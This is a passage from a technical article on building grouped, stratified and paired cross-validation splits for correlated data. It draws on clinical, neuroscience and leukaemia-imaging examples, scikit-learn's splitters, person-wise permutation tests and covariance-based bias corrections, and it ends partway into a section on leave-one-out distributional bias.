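# Grouped, Stratified and Paired Cross-Validation Splits for Dependent Examples in Model Evaluation

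## Why correlated examples mislead cross-validation, and how folds are built instead

Cross-validation estimates how well a predictive model will do on new data by repeatedly holding out a different part of a dataset, training the model on the rest, and testing it on the held-out part. *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the user guide for the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, describes the most common version, k-fold cross-validation. A researcher divides the examples into k parts of about equal size, called folds, then trains the model on k − 1 folds and tests it on the remaining one. The researcher repeats this until each fold has served once as the test set, and reports the average of the k scores.

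That average describes new data only if the test examples behave like new data. People usually justify this by assuming that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that the same process generates each one independently of the others. Many datasets violate this assumption. For example, a clinic takes forty recordings of the same patient, a laboratory measures many brain responses to the same picture, or someone studying a language model writes a true and a false version of the same statement. Examples that share a source form a group, and they are correlated, meaning that they resemble one another more than they resemble the rest of the data. A random split, which some authors call row-wise or record-wise, assigns examples to folds one at a time and ignores groups. It therefore puts siblings (members of one group) in both the training and test sets, so the model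 is trained on near-copies of its test examples.

Splitting correlated examples between training and test sets is a form of leakage, even if no row appears in both. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), an audit of flight models for very small drones, defines leakage as any information that enters fitting, model selection, preprocessing or evaluation but would not be available in the intended use. This familiar mistake is third on the half-joking list in *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019), which recommends a grouped split, where each group is placed entirely in training or entirely in test.

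### Scoring by recognising the group

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) uses four imaginary people to show how correlated recordings can inflate accuracy. Two healthy people walk at a constant 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each contributes ten recordings, and a classifier must diagnose Parkinson's from walking speed. Under a random split, the training set includes other recordings of the person being tested. A recording at 0.4 can then be matched to the slow healthy person, because nobody with Parkinson's walks at that speed. Accuracy is 100%, but the classifier has learned to tell the four people apart and almost nothing about Parkinson's. When each person is held out in turn, it misclassifies the slow healthy person and the fast patient, and accuracy is about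 50%.

A simple additive model gives the general case:

signal = class effect + group effect + noise

The class effect is the same in every group and is the only part that carries over to a new one. The group effect is drawn once per group and shared by all its members, while the noise is drawn separately for each example. A new group's effect is unrelated to the class, so it is useless for prediction. But members of the same group usually share a label, so a model that has trained on some of them can label the rest by recognising the group effect.

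Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, used this model in a controlled experiment on simulated radio recordings, each cut into 50 segments. The class shifted only the first of the 20 features, and the recording effect changed only the other 19. The best accuracy any classifier can reach on an unseen recording is then Φ(Δ/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, Δ is the distance between the classes and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Shulman set this limit to about 0.65 and trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on eight recordings per class. With no recording effect, balanced accuracy was 0.63 under the random split and 0.62 under the grouped split. When the recording effect was as large as the noise, the two scores were 0.90 and 0.57. When it was four times as large, they were 1.00 and 0.50.

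So the random split's score rose to 1.00 while the score on new recordings fell to chance, 0.50. The final gap of 0.50 is wider than the 0.35 between a perfect score and the attainable 0.65, because the forest lost the one weak feature that identified the class among 19 strong features that identified recordings.

Cover's theorem on linear separation explains why memorising is so easy. If N points lie in general position in p dimensions, a plane can separate them under any labelling when N is at most p, and under half of all labellings when N is 2p. Sixteen recordings in 19 dimensions fall within the first case, so a linear model can memorise them whatever their labels. A forest is not limited to planes and can memorise more recordings. With 32 recordings per class and a recording effect twice the noise, the random split still gave a score of 0.97. The extra recordings did make the grouped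 score more precise, narrowing its 95% interval from ±0.13 with two recordings per class to ±0.03 with 32.

Simulations can also test classifiers on newly generated subjects, a check that real data rarely allow. Saeb and colleagues used the same kind of model, with a disease effect, a subject effect and variation within subjects, and tested each trained classifier on ten new subjects. The grouped split gave an error estimate close to the true error, while the random split's estimate was far too low, especially when there were few subjects.

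### How often a random split exposes a test example

The chance that a test example has a sibling in training follows from a short argument. Suppose a group has m members and a random split deals the data into k folds. Pick one member as the test example. Each of its m − 1 siblings falls into the same fold with a probability of about 1/k. All of them do so with a probability of about (1/k)^(m−1), and in every other case at least one sibling is in training. Hence

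exposure ≈ 1 − (1/k)^(m−1)

With five folds, this is 80% for pairs, 96% for groups of three, and within about one in two million of certainty for groups of ten. The formula assumes that siblings are assigned to folds independently, but real folds have a fixed size, so the test example takes up one of the places a sibling might have had. True exposure is therefore slightly higher. For a pair among 100 examples in five folds, it is 1 − 19/99, or 80.8%.

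Using more folds makes the problem worse, even though it is often seen as more rigorous. When examples come in pairs, going from five folds to ten raises the chance that a held-out example's partner is in the training set from 80% to 90%. In leave-one-out cross-validation, where each example is its own fold, every example that has a sibling is exposed this way.

A classifier may gain nothing from exposure. In Shulman's experiment, nearly every test segment had siblings in training at every setting, yet the two splits agreed to within 0.01 when the recording effect was zero. The damage depends on exposure, the size of the group effect, and the model's capacity to use that effect.

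### Four ways to split one table

The example has twelve recordings from six people, three of them ill and three well. Persons A and B gave three recordings each, C and D gave two each, and E and F gave one each. The last four columns of the table show which fold each recording is tested in under four designs. The first, second and fourth designs use three folds.

| Recording | Person | Class | Random | Grouped | Leave-one-group-out | Stratified grouped |
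|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | ill | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A | ill | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A | ill | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | B | well | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | B | well | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | B | well | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | C | ill | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | C | ill | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | D | well | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | D | well | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 | E | ill | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 12 | F | well | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

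**Random k-fold** shuffles the twelve rows and cuts the shuffled list into three folds of four. The column shows one possible draw. In this draw, all eight recordings of A, B and C have a sibling in the training set when they are tested. Both of D's recordings landed in fold 3, and E and F have no siblings. Eight is close to the exact average for this table, which is 8.6.

**Grouped k-fold.** Here people, not recordings, are dealt into folds. The program code of scikit-learn sorts the groups from largest to smallest and puts each in turn into whichever fold has the fewest examples so far. B goes to fold 1, A to fold 2 and D to fold 3. C joins D, whose fold is the lightest; F then joins B, and E joins A. Every fold has four recordings, and no person is on both sides. But the rule never looks at the class column. Fold 1 contains four recordings of well people and none of ill ones, fold 2 the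 reverse. (With shuffling switched on, the same function evens out the number of groups per fold and disregards their size.)

**Leave-one-group-out** uses each person in turn as the whole test set, which makes six folds and six trained models. This is grouped k-fold with k equal to the number of groups. According to scikit-learn's *LeaveOneGroupOut* documentation, the group can also be the year of collection, which splits the data by time. This design uses the most training data, with nine to eleven recordings per fold here compared with eight in the other designs. It also produces the smallest test sets, and when each person has only one label, every test set contains a single class.

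**Stratified grouped k-fold** keeps each group in a single fold and tries to give every fold about the same proportions of some variable, normally the class. scikit-learn does this greedily. It sorts the groups by how uneven their class counts are, so large groups with a single class come first, and then tries each group in every fold. For each trial, it calculates the share of each class that every fold would hold, takes the standard deviation of those shares across folds, and averages over the classes. The group goes to the fold that gives the lowest average, with ties going to the fold with the fewest examples.

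On the toy table the order is A, B, C, D, E, F. A goes to fold 1. B would balance the classes equally well in any fold, so the tie-break sends it to fold 2, which is empty. C would do equally well in fold 2 or fold 3, and goes to fold 3 because it is still empty. D would do equally well in fold 1 or fold 3, and goes to fold 3 because it holds two recordings and fold 1 holds three. E goes to fold 2, the only fold without an ill person, and F goes to fold 1, the only fold without a well person. Fold 1 now has 3 ill and 1 well recordings, fold 2 has 1 ill and 3 well, and fold 3 has 2 of each.

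With four recordings to a fold, no grouped split of this table can do better, since the fold that contains A has three ill recordings and room for only one more. If fold sizes may differ, pairing A with B, C with D and E with F gives folds of six, four and two recordings, each half ill. The greedy rule misses this split because its measure rates both splits equally, with each class divided 3, 2 and 1 across the folds, and the tie-break had already put B in an empty fold instead of with A. In other datasets, according to scikit-learn's documentation for *StratifiedGroupKFold*, a few large groups can make stratification impossible. Printing the class counts of every fold before training is an easy way to catch such imbalances.

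The newer scikit-learn user guide describes class stratification as a workaround for an engineering problem rather than a statistical one. Without it, a fold may contain no examples of a rare class, which leaves some metrics undefined. The guide adds that stratification makes folds more alike than they would be by chance, so the spread of scores across folds understates the real uncertainty.

### Grouping by stimulus and stratifying by stimulus

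Grouping and stratifying by the same variable have opposite effects. Suppose an experimenter shows each of several pictures three times, records the brain's response each time, and wants to decode the category of the object in the picture, using three folds.

Stimulus-grouped folds keep all three responses to a picture together, so the decoder is never tested on a picture it was trained on. Stimulus-stratified folds spread the responses to each picture evenly across the folds, here one per fold, so whenever the decoder is tested on a response, the other two responses to the same picture are in the training set. Exposure is 100%, against 89% for a random split by the formula above. Stratifying by picture therefore doesn't control for picture, and it leaks more than splitting at random.

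This mistake is easy to make in scikit-learn. Its stratified splitter balances whatever variable is passed as the class label, so passing picture names there produces stimulus-stratified folds. If the user passes the picture names as groups instead, the splitter prints a warning and ignores them when building the folds. The experiment needs a class-stratified, stimulus-grouped split, which balances object categories across folds and keeps all examples of each picture in the same fold.

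Stimulus-stratified folds are still useful for measuring how much a model's score rises when training and test share groups. They guarantee that every test example has siblings in training, so the score they produce is a clean version of the confounded baseline needed for that comparison.

### A score needs a target population

A random split is not wrong in itself, because cross-validation estimates performance under a particular way of drawing new cases. The new cases a score is meant to apply to are its target population, and we can't judge whether 90% is too high until someone specifies that population. The drone audit, for example, does not claim that every random split is invalid. It tests only whether sharing a recording changes the score when the stated aim is to predict a new flight.

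Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019) prove in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* that ordinary cross-validation is unbiased whenever test folds have the same statistical relation to their training folds as future cases will have to the training data. They model each outcome as a function of the measured features, plus an effect b for its group, plus noise. Suppose each group is a patient, and a hospital wants predictions for patients already in the training data. Each patient's b is the same in training and in use, and a random split reproduces this, so the score is unbiased. If the patients will be new, their values of b will be new draws, but a random split still tests the model on patients it was trained on, so the score is biased. Rabinowicz and Rosset add that researchers often avoid ordinary cross-validation on correlated data because they mistakenly believe it never applies.

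They also give the size of the error. For squared loss,

true error − expected cross-validation error = 2 × (C₁ − C₂)

where C₁ is the average covariance between prediction and outcome inside the cross-validation, and C₂ the same covariance for the future cases, both taken with the features fixed. For new groups C₂ is zero, since nothing in training bears on a group effect not yet drawn. C₁ is positive if the model has picked up the group effects of its test examples from their siblings. Cross-validation then understates the error by exactly twice the covariance it borrowed. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, show that the condition for unbiasedness holds for any measure of loss, and derive similar expressions for the usual losses in classification. Both papers add an estimate of this bias to the ordinary score instead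 of changing the folds. That suits spatial data, where there may be no clean groups to hold out, but it requires a model of the correlations, whereas grouped folds require only a column of group labels.

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) records an early dispute about how the target should determine the split, with the views of two reviewers and a reply from Saeb's team. Max Little objected that data clustered by person can still be i.i.d. draws from a mixture of people. A random split of such data satisfies the textbook assumptions, while a split by person breaks them because the people in training and the people in test then have different distributions. This argument is sound when the model will be used on the same people it was trained on. Gaël Varoquaux pointed out that the expected error can be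 an average over people, which requires each person's data to be entirely in training or entirely in test, or it can be conditional on people already known, in which case each person should have data in both. A diagnostic tool for new patients needs the average over people, and Little's mixture is i.i.d. only when the error is conditional on known people.

A random split is often wrong even when the model will be used on people already in its training data. Saeb and colleagues point out that forecasting a patient's future state requires a split by time, because a random split would let the model learn from recordings made after the moment it is predicting. Testing how a model performs at a new hospital requires holding out whole hospitals, and testing it on a new person watching a new video requires a joint hold-out of both people and videos.

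The choice of target also determines how many independent units a dataset contains. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 short stretches of EEG (electrical brain activity measured at the scalp) from 30 people. For a claim about new people, that dataset has 30 independent units, however many stretches each recording is cut into. They note that repeating a random split a hundred times with new shuffles gives a more stable estimate, but still of the wrong quantity.

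### What the difference between two scores estimates

The natural way to measure the harm is to run both splits and subtract:

estimated bias = confounded baseline − score with the groups held out

For accuracy, a positive difference (negative for an error rate) means that sharing groups made the model look better. The difference equals the bias relative to the target population only if the held-out score is a fair estimate for that population and the two runs differ only in whether groups are shared. The second condition fails more often than one might expect, and it can fail in at least four ways.

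Differences in training-set size can distort a comparison between splits. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) explains that cross-validation with m training examples estimates the average performance of models trained on m examples, not that of the final model, which is trained on all the data. Two splits with different m therefore estimate different quantities, even when the examples aren't grouped. On the toy table, random 3-fold trains models on eight recordings, while leave-one-group-out trains them on nine to eleven, so comparing the two would make the bias look smaller than it is.

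Training sets with the same number of rows can differ in diversity. In the toy table, the random and grouped 3-fold splits both train on eight recordings, but in the draw shown, those recordings come from five people under the random split and only four under the grouped one. Little argued that subject-wise splits make models underfit, because removing a person can remove part of the pattern, and that this could explain the gaps Saeb's team found. If the target is new people, the deployed model will lack data on them too, so the score should include that loss. But the deployed model will have trained on all six people, whereas each model in the grouped split trained on only four. Little's objection holds for the part of the gap caused by this difference, which is an artefact and shrinks as the number of groups grows.

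People, pictures and recordings also differ in difficulty, and a grouped fold may contain very few of them. The study *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation* had 24 minipigs with three blood samples each, and tested on two animals at a time. Two animals can easily be unrepresentative of the other 22. The study recommends running both random and grouped splits, because the random one overestimates performance and the grouped one underestimates it. This gives a useful range, but leakage explains only the overestimate. With two animals in the test set, a single fold can err in either direction, and only an average over many of the 276 possible pairs is stable. Varoquaux similarly advises testing on 10 to 20% of the data and repeating the split many times, instead of leaving out one unit at a time.

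Class balance is the fourth. In the grouped column of the toy table, two of the three test folds contain a single class, and their training sets have six recordings of the other class and only two of the class being tested. A classifier that favours the majority class in its training set will lose points on those folds whether or not it has learned anything about illness, and its score can fall below chance. Subtracting that score from the baseline would attribute the whole loss to leakage.

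Researchers can remove some of these differences by design. A matched baseline is a confounded baseline retrained on the same reduced data as the held-out condition, so that only the test groups differ. With paired folds, researchers score one trained model on two test sets, one that shares groups with the training data and one that does not, so training size and diversity are identical. The test sets may still differ in difficulty, and the comparison cannot reveal anything that distorts both scores alike. In Little's example, all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than all the patients. A model that detects age will do well both on people it has seen and on people it has not, so the estimated bias will be close to zero.

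## Diagnosing patients: splitting by person or by record

Medical datasets often hold many records from few people, but a diagnostic tool has to work on new people. In a walking-speed example that Saeb and colleagues made up, accuracy was 100% when the model was tested on people it had trained on and about 50% when it was tested on new people. The example has only four people and shows only that the problem can arise. Saeb and colleagues also measured the problem on real recordings and searched for it in published studies.

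### Evidence from phones and wearables

The recordings came from 30 people who carried a smartphone while walking, going up and down stairs, sitting, standing and lying down. The public dataset divides the phone's motion signals into 2.56-second windows, each described by 561 features. That makes 10,299 records, or about 343 per person. Saeb and colleagues trained random forests of 50 trees to identify the activity, using 2, 10 or 30 people and 2, 10 or 30 folds, and repeated the procedure 100 times with new draws of people and folds.

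With two people and two folds, the grouped split trained on one person and tested on the other, giving an error of 27%. The error fell to 9% with 30 people in two folds, and levelled off at around 7% with 30 folds, when each forest trained on 29 people. The random split gave an error of 2% with only two people, and adding people or folds made no significant difference. Anyone who saw only that 2% would conclude that two volunteers are enough to build an activity recogniser.

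This task is activity recognition rather than diagnosis, and the leak works differently from the one in the walking-speed example. All 30 people performed the same six activities, so recognising the person alone doesn't help predict the label. Instead, a random split gives the forest examples of how that person climbs stairs, for instance. An app that each user first calibrates on themselves would have much the same advantage. In a diagnostic dataset, each person normally has one label, so recognising the person is enough to predict it, and the leak can distort the results more.

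In the team's simulations, the gap between the random and grouped splits' errors was greatest when there were few people and the person effect was large. Each simulated person had 100 records of ten features, and the disease shifted every feature by one unit. The standard deviations of the person effect and of the variation between one person's records each ranged from 0 to 2. With few people, increasing only the person effect left the random split's error unchanged but steeply raised the grouped split's error. The gap narrowed as the number of people grew from 4 to 32, because a forest is less able to tell many people apart, but the gap did not close.

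To find out how common the mistake was, Saeb and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers from 2010 onwards that had "wearable", "smartphone" or "accelerometer" in the title and mentioned cross-validation. They screened the first 200 of 369 results and kept 62 papers that predicted a clinical or rehabilitation outcome from several records per person. Of these, 28 (45%) had split by record and 34 by person. One of their rules was to count a paper as splitting by record if it had more folds than participants, since a split by person allows at most one fold per participant.

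They could extract an accuracy from 47 of the papers. The median error was 5.6% in those that split by record and 13.0% in those that split by person. This comparison is weaker evidence than the activity experiment because the two sets of papers studied different conditions with different sensors, which may explain some of the gap in error. Those differences don't affect the count of 28. Readers didn't seem to mind how a paper had split its data, since the median number of citations was 9.0 for splitting by record and 10.5 for splitting by person.

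### The objection that people differ

Max Little, who reviewed the paper, agreed that classifiers can learn to recognise people but thought that splitting by person was often the wrong remedy. In the exchange published as Little and colleagues, he argued that records clustered by person can still be independent draws from one mixture of people, and that a random split preserves this mixture while a split by person breaks it up.

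Little supported this with voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. For one feature, he used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution, to compare each person's values with everyone else's. Every person's values differed from the rest, but successive recordings of the same person were almost uncorrelated, with a mean absolute correlation of 0.06. He concluded that the records were in effect independent, so a grouped split had no dependence to remove and introduced a mismatch between the training and test data.

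Both observations can be correct without supporting the conclusion, because Little's mixture describes new records of known people, while a diagnostic tool is used on new people. If the study recruited its participants at random from the population that future patients come from, each person held out of training is a random draw from that population, just as each future patient is. The mismatch that Little found between one person and the rest will then also occur when the tool is used, so an evaluation that avoids it is too easy.

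The low correlation doesn't help his case either, because he calculated it within each person, around that person's own average. Write a record as a person effect with variance τ² plus independent noise with variance σ². Two records of the same person then have these correlations:

within that person = 0

across the population = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the person effect has twice the standard deviation of the noise, the population correlation between two records from the same person is 0.8. A person's records can therefore look independent once we know whose they are, yet still be very similar compared with other people's records. The clustering that Little observed is this population correlation.

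The activity data allow a rough check of Little's suspicion that grouped splits make models underfit. Increasing the training set from 15 people to 29 reduced the grouped error from 9% to 7%, where it levelled off, compared with 2% for the random split. Having too few people in the training set may explain the two-point drop, but adding the one remaining person to a training set of 29 would hardly close the five-point gap that is left.

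He is right to warn that a grouped split does not remove confounds, and Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer in the exchange, agreed. Varoquaux gave the example of a model that estimates age from brain scans. Elderly people tend to move more in the scanner, and movement alters the image, so the model might detect movement instead of ageing. Relying on movement would work just as well on new people. The researchers ruled out this explanation by testing the model on a subset of scans in which age and movement were uncorrelated.

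Saeb's team held to its position, which is the right one for diagnosing new patients, and remarked that under a random split a model could diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. But it conceded that grouped splits have another weakness, because the developer sees the scores for the test people even if the algorithm was never trained on them. Each adjustment made after looking at those scores fits the method to the test people a little more. The team proposed isolating the test people from the start or running a preregistered replication.

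### Permuting diagnoses person by person

If a classifier scores higher when the data are split by record than by person, it benefits from having the same people in the training and test sets, but it may not be using identity as a stand-in for the diagnosis. Shuffling the diagnoses between people, while giving all of each person's records the same diagnosis, can test whether it is.

An ordinary permutation test shuffles labels record by record, retrains the classifier on the shuffled labels and measures its accuracy. Repeating this many times gives a null distribution, the range of scores to expect when there is nothing to learn. But this shuffle gives each person a mixture of labels, so it destroys the link between identity and label along with the medical signal. In a balanced study, the null distribution then centres on 0.5, and a classifier that only recognises people will easily score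 higher.

Person-wise permutation instead moves all of one person's labels as a block, so each person still has a single diagnosis, but a randomly assigned one. A model can still predict these labels by recognising people from the training set, but not by detecting the disease. If the null distribution under a given split lies above 0.5, recognising people raises scores under that split.

In the walking-speed example, there are six ways to label two of the four people as ill. Each person walks at a different constant speed, so a random split can give 100% accuracy under all six labellings. Getting 100% with the real diagnoses is therefore not evidence of a link between speed and disease. With only six possible labellings, the check's p-value can't fall below one in six, even for a perfect marker of the disease, so the check needs more than a handful of people.

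In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021) applied this check from earlier work to a field where some studies had reported near-perfect classification. They recruited 20 autistic and 20 typically developing children, matched on age, sex, height and IQ. Each child reached for a bottle to put it in a box, pour from it or pass it to someone. Cameras tracked markers on the hand, and at regular points in the movement they recorded the wrist's speed, acceleration, jerk and height, and how wide the grip was. The researchers kept 40 movements per child, or 1,600 in all.

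A support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary through the feature space, scored every movement, and the average score over a child's movements decided that child's diagnosis. In the record-wise design with ten folds, each fold contained four movements from every child. Stratifying the folds by person in this way guarantees that the model trains on other movements from every child in the test fold, which gives a clean baseline for performance confounded by the child's identity.

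That baseline was 1.00. With whole children held out, accuracy was 0.75 (standard error 0.06), which was above chance (p = 0.010). The estimated bias is therefore 0.25. Accuracy was already perfect with four children when records were split at random. When children were held out, it was at chance with four and with ten, reached 0.61 with twenty, and was still rising at 39. Little's point about underfitting applies more strongly here than in the activity data, since a model trained on many more children might do better than 0.75.

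The researchers then trained a classifier to name the child instead of the diagnosis. It identified all 40 children perfectly. Finally they permuted the diagnoses child by child. With records split across folds, every score in the null distribution was above 0.5, and the real score of 1.00 did not stand out from it (p = 0.170). Since no score can exceed 1.00, and the study used 100 permutations, this p-value implies that about 17 of the meaningless labellings also produced perfect accuracy. With children held out, the null centred on about 0.5, as it should, and the real score of 0.75 exceeded it (p = 0.01). (Leaving out one person at a time can push such a null lower by unbalancing the classes in training.)

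Cavallo and colleagues conclude that the classifiers trained by record did not learn the difference between autistic and typical movement, but the check supports a slightly weaker claim. No score can exceed a perfect null score, so the check can't show whether a classifier learned anything about autism in addition to the children's identities. The grouped score can show this, and it also gave some indication of which movements were informative. The classifier correctly classified 33 of the 40 children from passing movements alone, 27 from pouring and 24 from placing, though the result for placing was no better than chance.

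Splitting by record can also produce a worse classifier. Most methods have hyperparameters, settings that researchers choose by comparing scores on part of the training data. Cavallo and colleagues chose them once with records split at random and once with each child's records kept together, then tested both classifiers on unseen children. Accuracy was 0.58 after tuning by record, which was not distinguishable from chance, and 0.75 after tuning by child. Presumably the random split favoured settings that helped the classifier memorise individual children. Testing on unseen children revealed the lower accuracy but could not correct it. Baygin and colleagues therefore require groups to stay whole in both the inner loop, which selects the settings, and the outer loop, which tests the result.

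Label permutation has other uses, including correcting the score when researchers hold out people and videos together.

### Eye, patient or hospital

The person is not always the right unit to hold out. A retinal scan belongs to an eye, the eye to a patient, and the patient to a hospital. Holding out a hospital also holds out its patients and their eyes, but holding out a patient leaves other patients from the same hospital in training. In their guide to model validation, Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with three datasets that differ in which unit should be held out.

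| Records | Unit to hold out | Accuracy with units shared | Accuracy with units held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 stretches of EEG | 30 people | 97.0% | 71.0% |
| 400 eye scans | 200 patients | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| 600 examinations | 3 clinical centres | 93.0% | 76.7% |

The researchers constructed these examples, fixing the counts of correct and incorrect predictions in advance to illustrate each mistake. The size of the gaps is therefore not evidence about real eyes or hospitals, but the examples show how the same kind of table can support different claims.

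In the eye dataset, each patient contributed both eyes. A split by eye can put a patient's left eye in the training set and the right eye in the test set, so the model can use anatomy that the two eyes share. The 95.0% figure is therefore wrong for new patients, but it could be fair for a clinic that has already diagnosed one eye and wants a prediction for the other.

Results from the multicentre dataset can be misleading even when no patient appears in both the training and test sets. Scanners, software, referral patterns and disease frequency vary between centres, and a model can use these differences as a shortcut to the diagnosis. A mixed-centre split suits a tool that will be used only in the same three centres, but a claim about a fourth requires holding out whole centres. The drop from 93.0% to 76.7% would then combine the loss of the shortcut with a real change in patients and equipment.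 A tool moved to a new hospital would face both, but the size of the drop doesn't show how much each contributes.

The level of grouping also determines how much evidence there is. Baygin and colleagues give a standard approximation for groups of similar size:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of records, m the average number per group and ρ the correlation between records of the same group. For 600 stretches of EEG, with 20 per person and a correlation of 0.6, this gives about 48. For 600 examinations from three centres, m is 200, and a correlation of only 0.1 leaves about 29. As the correlation approaches 1, the effective sample size approaches 3. Adding examinations does little for a claim about new hospitals if all of them come from the same three.

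When groups differ in size, the accuracy also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose a model is right on 90% of one person's 90 records and 50% of another person's 10. The accuracy over all records is 86%, but the average over the two people is 70%. Baygin and colleagues recommend reporting both, along with the score for each group. In their EEG example, everyone has 20 records and both averages are 71.0%, but individual scores still range from 50% to 95%.

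### A real test on leukaemia cells

*A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026) uses the C-NMC 2019 dataset, which has 10,661 training images of single blood cells from 73 people. The task is to tell leukaemic cells from normal ones. Many earlier studies had split the dataset image by image, and some reported accuracies close to 98%.

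Albzour compared both splits on the same images, with the same number of folds, the same features and the same two classifiers. The features came from EfficientNet-B0, an image network trained on ordinary photographs, which Albzour used without further training. Albzour measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random leukaemic cell a higher score than a random normal one. LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.920 when images were split at random and 0.880 when they were split by person. A support vector machine scored 0.916 and 0.878. Albzour reports that the random split inflated AUROC by 0.039 for both classifiers.

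This is much smaller than the gap in the autism study. Albzour suggests that frozen features limit the leak, because the network cannot adapt to one person's staining or cell texture, and that networks trained on the images themselves would show a larger gap. The ablation did not test this, so it can't establish how much of the 98% in earlier studies was due to leakage, particularly since those studies used other models and mostly reported other measures.

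The same classifiers scored lower still on a separate set of 1,867 images from 28 new people. LightGBM reached an AUROC of 0.744 and the support vector machine 0.781, about 0.14 and 0.10 below their scores in grouped cross-validation. Grouping by person had removed a known bias, but these further drops were larger than the ones grouping had caused. The images may have been collected under different conditions, or the 28 people may have been unusual. When Albzour resampled the test set by patient, even the best model in the benchmark, a fully trained EfficientNet-B0, had a 95% interval from 0.767 to 0.934.

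### Correcting the score instead of the folds

Yuval and Rosset keep the random folds and correct the score. They extend Rabinowicz and Rosset's correction from linear models with squared error to other models and the usual classification losses.

The idea is easiest to see with a yes-or-no diagnosis. Let y be 1 for a person who is ill, and ŷ be 1 when the model predicts illness. The model is wrong when exactly one of them is 1, so

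error = P(ŷ = 1) + P(y = 1) − 2 × P(ŷ = 1 and y = 1)

Suppose that illness is as common among future patients as in the dataset, and that the model predicts it equally often in both. Then only the last term can differ between cross-validation and deployment, and the difference depends on how strongly predictions and outcomes vary together, which is their covariance. The correction is

w_cv = 2 × [Cov(ŷ, y) in cross-validation − Cov(ŷ, y) in deployment]

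corrected error = cross-validation error + w_cv

In the autism study, half the children were autistic. Perfect predictions under the random split correspond to a covariance of 0.25. On held-out children, the classifier labelled about 75% of each group correctly, which corresponds to a covariance of 0.125. The correction w_cv is twice the difference, 2 × (0.25 − 0.125) = 0.25, and adding it to the random split's error of zero gives the 25% error measured on new children. This calculation used the held-out result, but Yuval and Rosset's method has to estimate w_cv without it.

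Their general formula applies to any loss of the form L₁(ŷ) − L₂(ŷ) × y + L₃(y):

w_cv = average of Cov(L₂(ŷᵢ), yᵢ) in cross-validation − Cov(L₂(ŷ), y) in deployment

Every loss for a yes-or-no outcome fits this form, with L₂(ŷ) equal to the loss when y is 0 minus the loss when y is 1. For the error rate, L₂ is 2ŷ − 1, which gives the factor of 2 above. For cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, L₂ is the log-odds of the predicted probability.

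With the features held fixed, the deployment term is again zero for a new patient measured on a new day. If the training data include the patient but not the day, the correction removes the advantage of training on records from the same day and keeps the advantage of training on records from the same patient. The same set of folds can therefore be used for several target populations.

To estimate the covariance, they fit a statistical model in which each outcome depends on the features plus random effects for its groups. They then use a parametric bootstrap: they draw new group effects from the fitted model, generate artificial outcomes for the existing features, and retrain the classifier on these outcomes. Over many repetitions, they measure how closely each held-out prediction follows its artificial outcome.

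The accuracy of the estimate depends on that statistical model, including the assumed distribution of the group effects and their estimated variance. The theory also assumes that training on the same data always produces the same predictions, and that the features of every case, in the dataset and in deployment, are independent draws from one distribution. The second assumption is harder to justify in medicine. The movements in the autism study identified each child perfectly, so a child's movements were more like one another than like a new child's. Yuval and Rosset say that a more general version of their formula allows the features to differ in this way, but they leave estimating it to future research.

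Where the assumptions hold, the correction can change which model is chosen. In one simulation, Yuval and Rosset generated 2,000 datasets, each with 110 observations from ten entities on five days, and compared logistic regressions that used two, seven or all ten of the relevant features. Ordinary cross-validation reversed the models' true order by cross-entropy on new entities and days, while the corrected score ranked them correctly. The simulated test cases kept the original features and changed only the group effects, so they satisfied the assumption about features by design.

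In a less controlled test, a neural network learned to detect smiles from about 2,000 pictures of 100 celebrities, and the researchers measured its true error on 900 other celebrities. Over 200 repetitions, the correction accounted for most of the gap between the ordinary cross-validation error and the error on the new celebrities. Retraining the whole network for every bootstrap draw would have taken too much computing, so the researchers recalculated only its last layer. They expect this shortcut to underestimate the bias, which would leave the corrected score somewhat too optimistic.

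## Leave-one-out scores below chance: keeping class balance when groups are held out

Sharing groups between training and test sets makes scores too high, but holding examples out can make them too low, sometimes far below chance. Removing an example for testing reduces its class's share of the training set.

Suppose we have ten examples, five positive and five negative, whose features are pure noise. Leave-one-out cross-validation tests each one with a model trained on the other nine. The fraction of positives in the training set is 4/9 when the held-out example is positive and 5/9 when it is negative. A model that learns nothing useful from the features may predict this fraction, which gives every positive a score of 0.44 and every negative 0.56.

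The AUC, called AUROC in the leukaemia study, is the share of positive–negative pairs in which the positive has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In this example the positive has the lower score in all 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0. A model that predicts minus the training average gives positives −4/9 and negatives −5/9, so it ranks every pair correctly and has an AUC of 1 without using any features.

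Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, call this effect distributional bias and prove that it occurs in every leave-one-out analysis. With N examples, of which a share μ are positive, the training average is

(μN − 1) / (N − 1) when a positive is held out

μN / (N − 1) when a negative is held out

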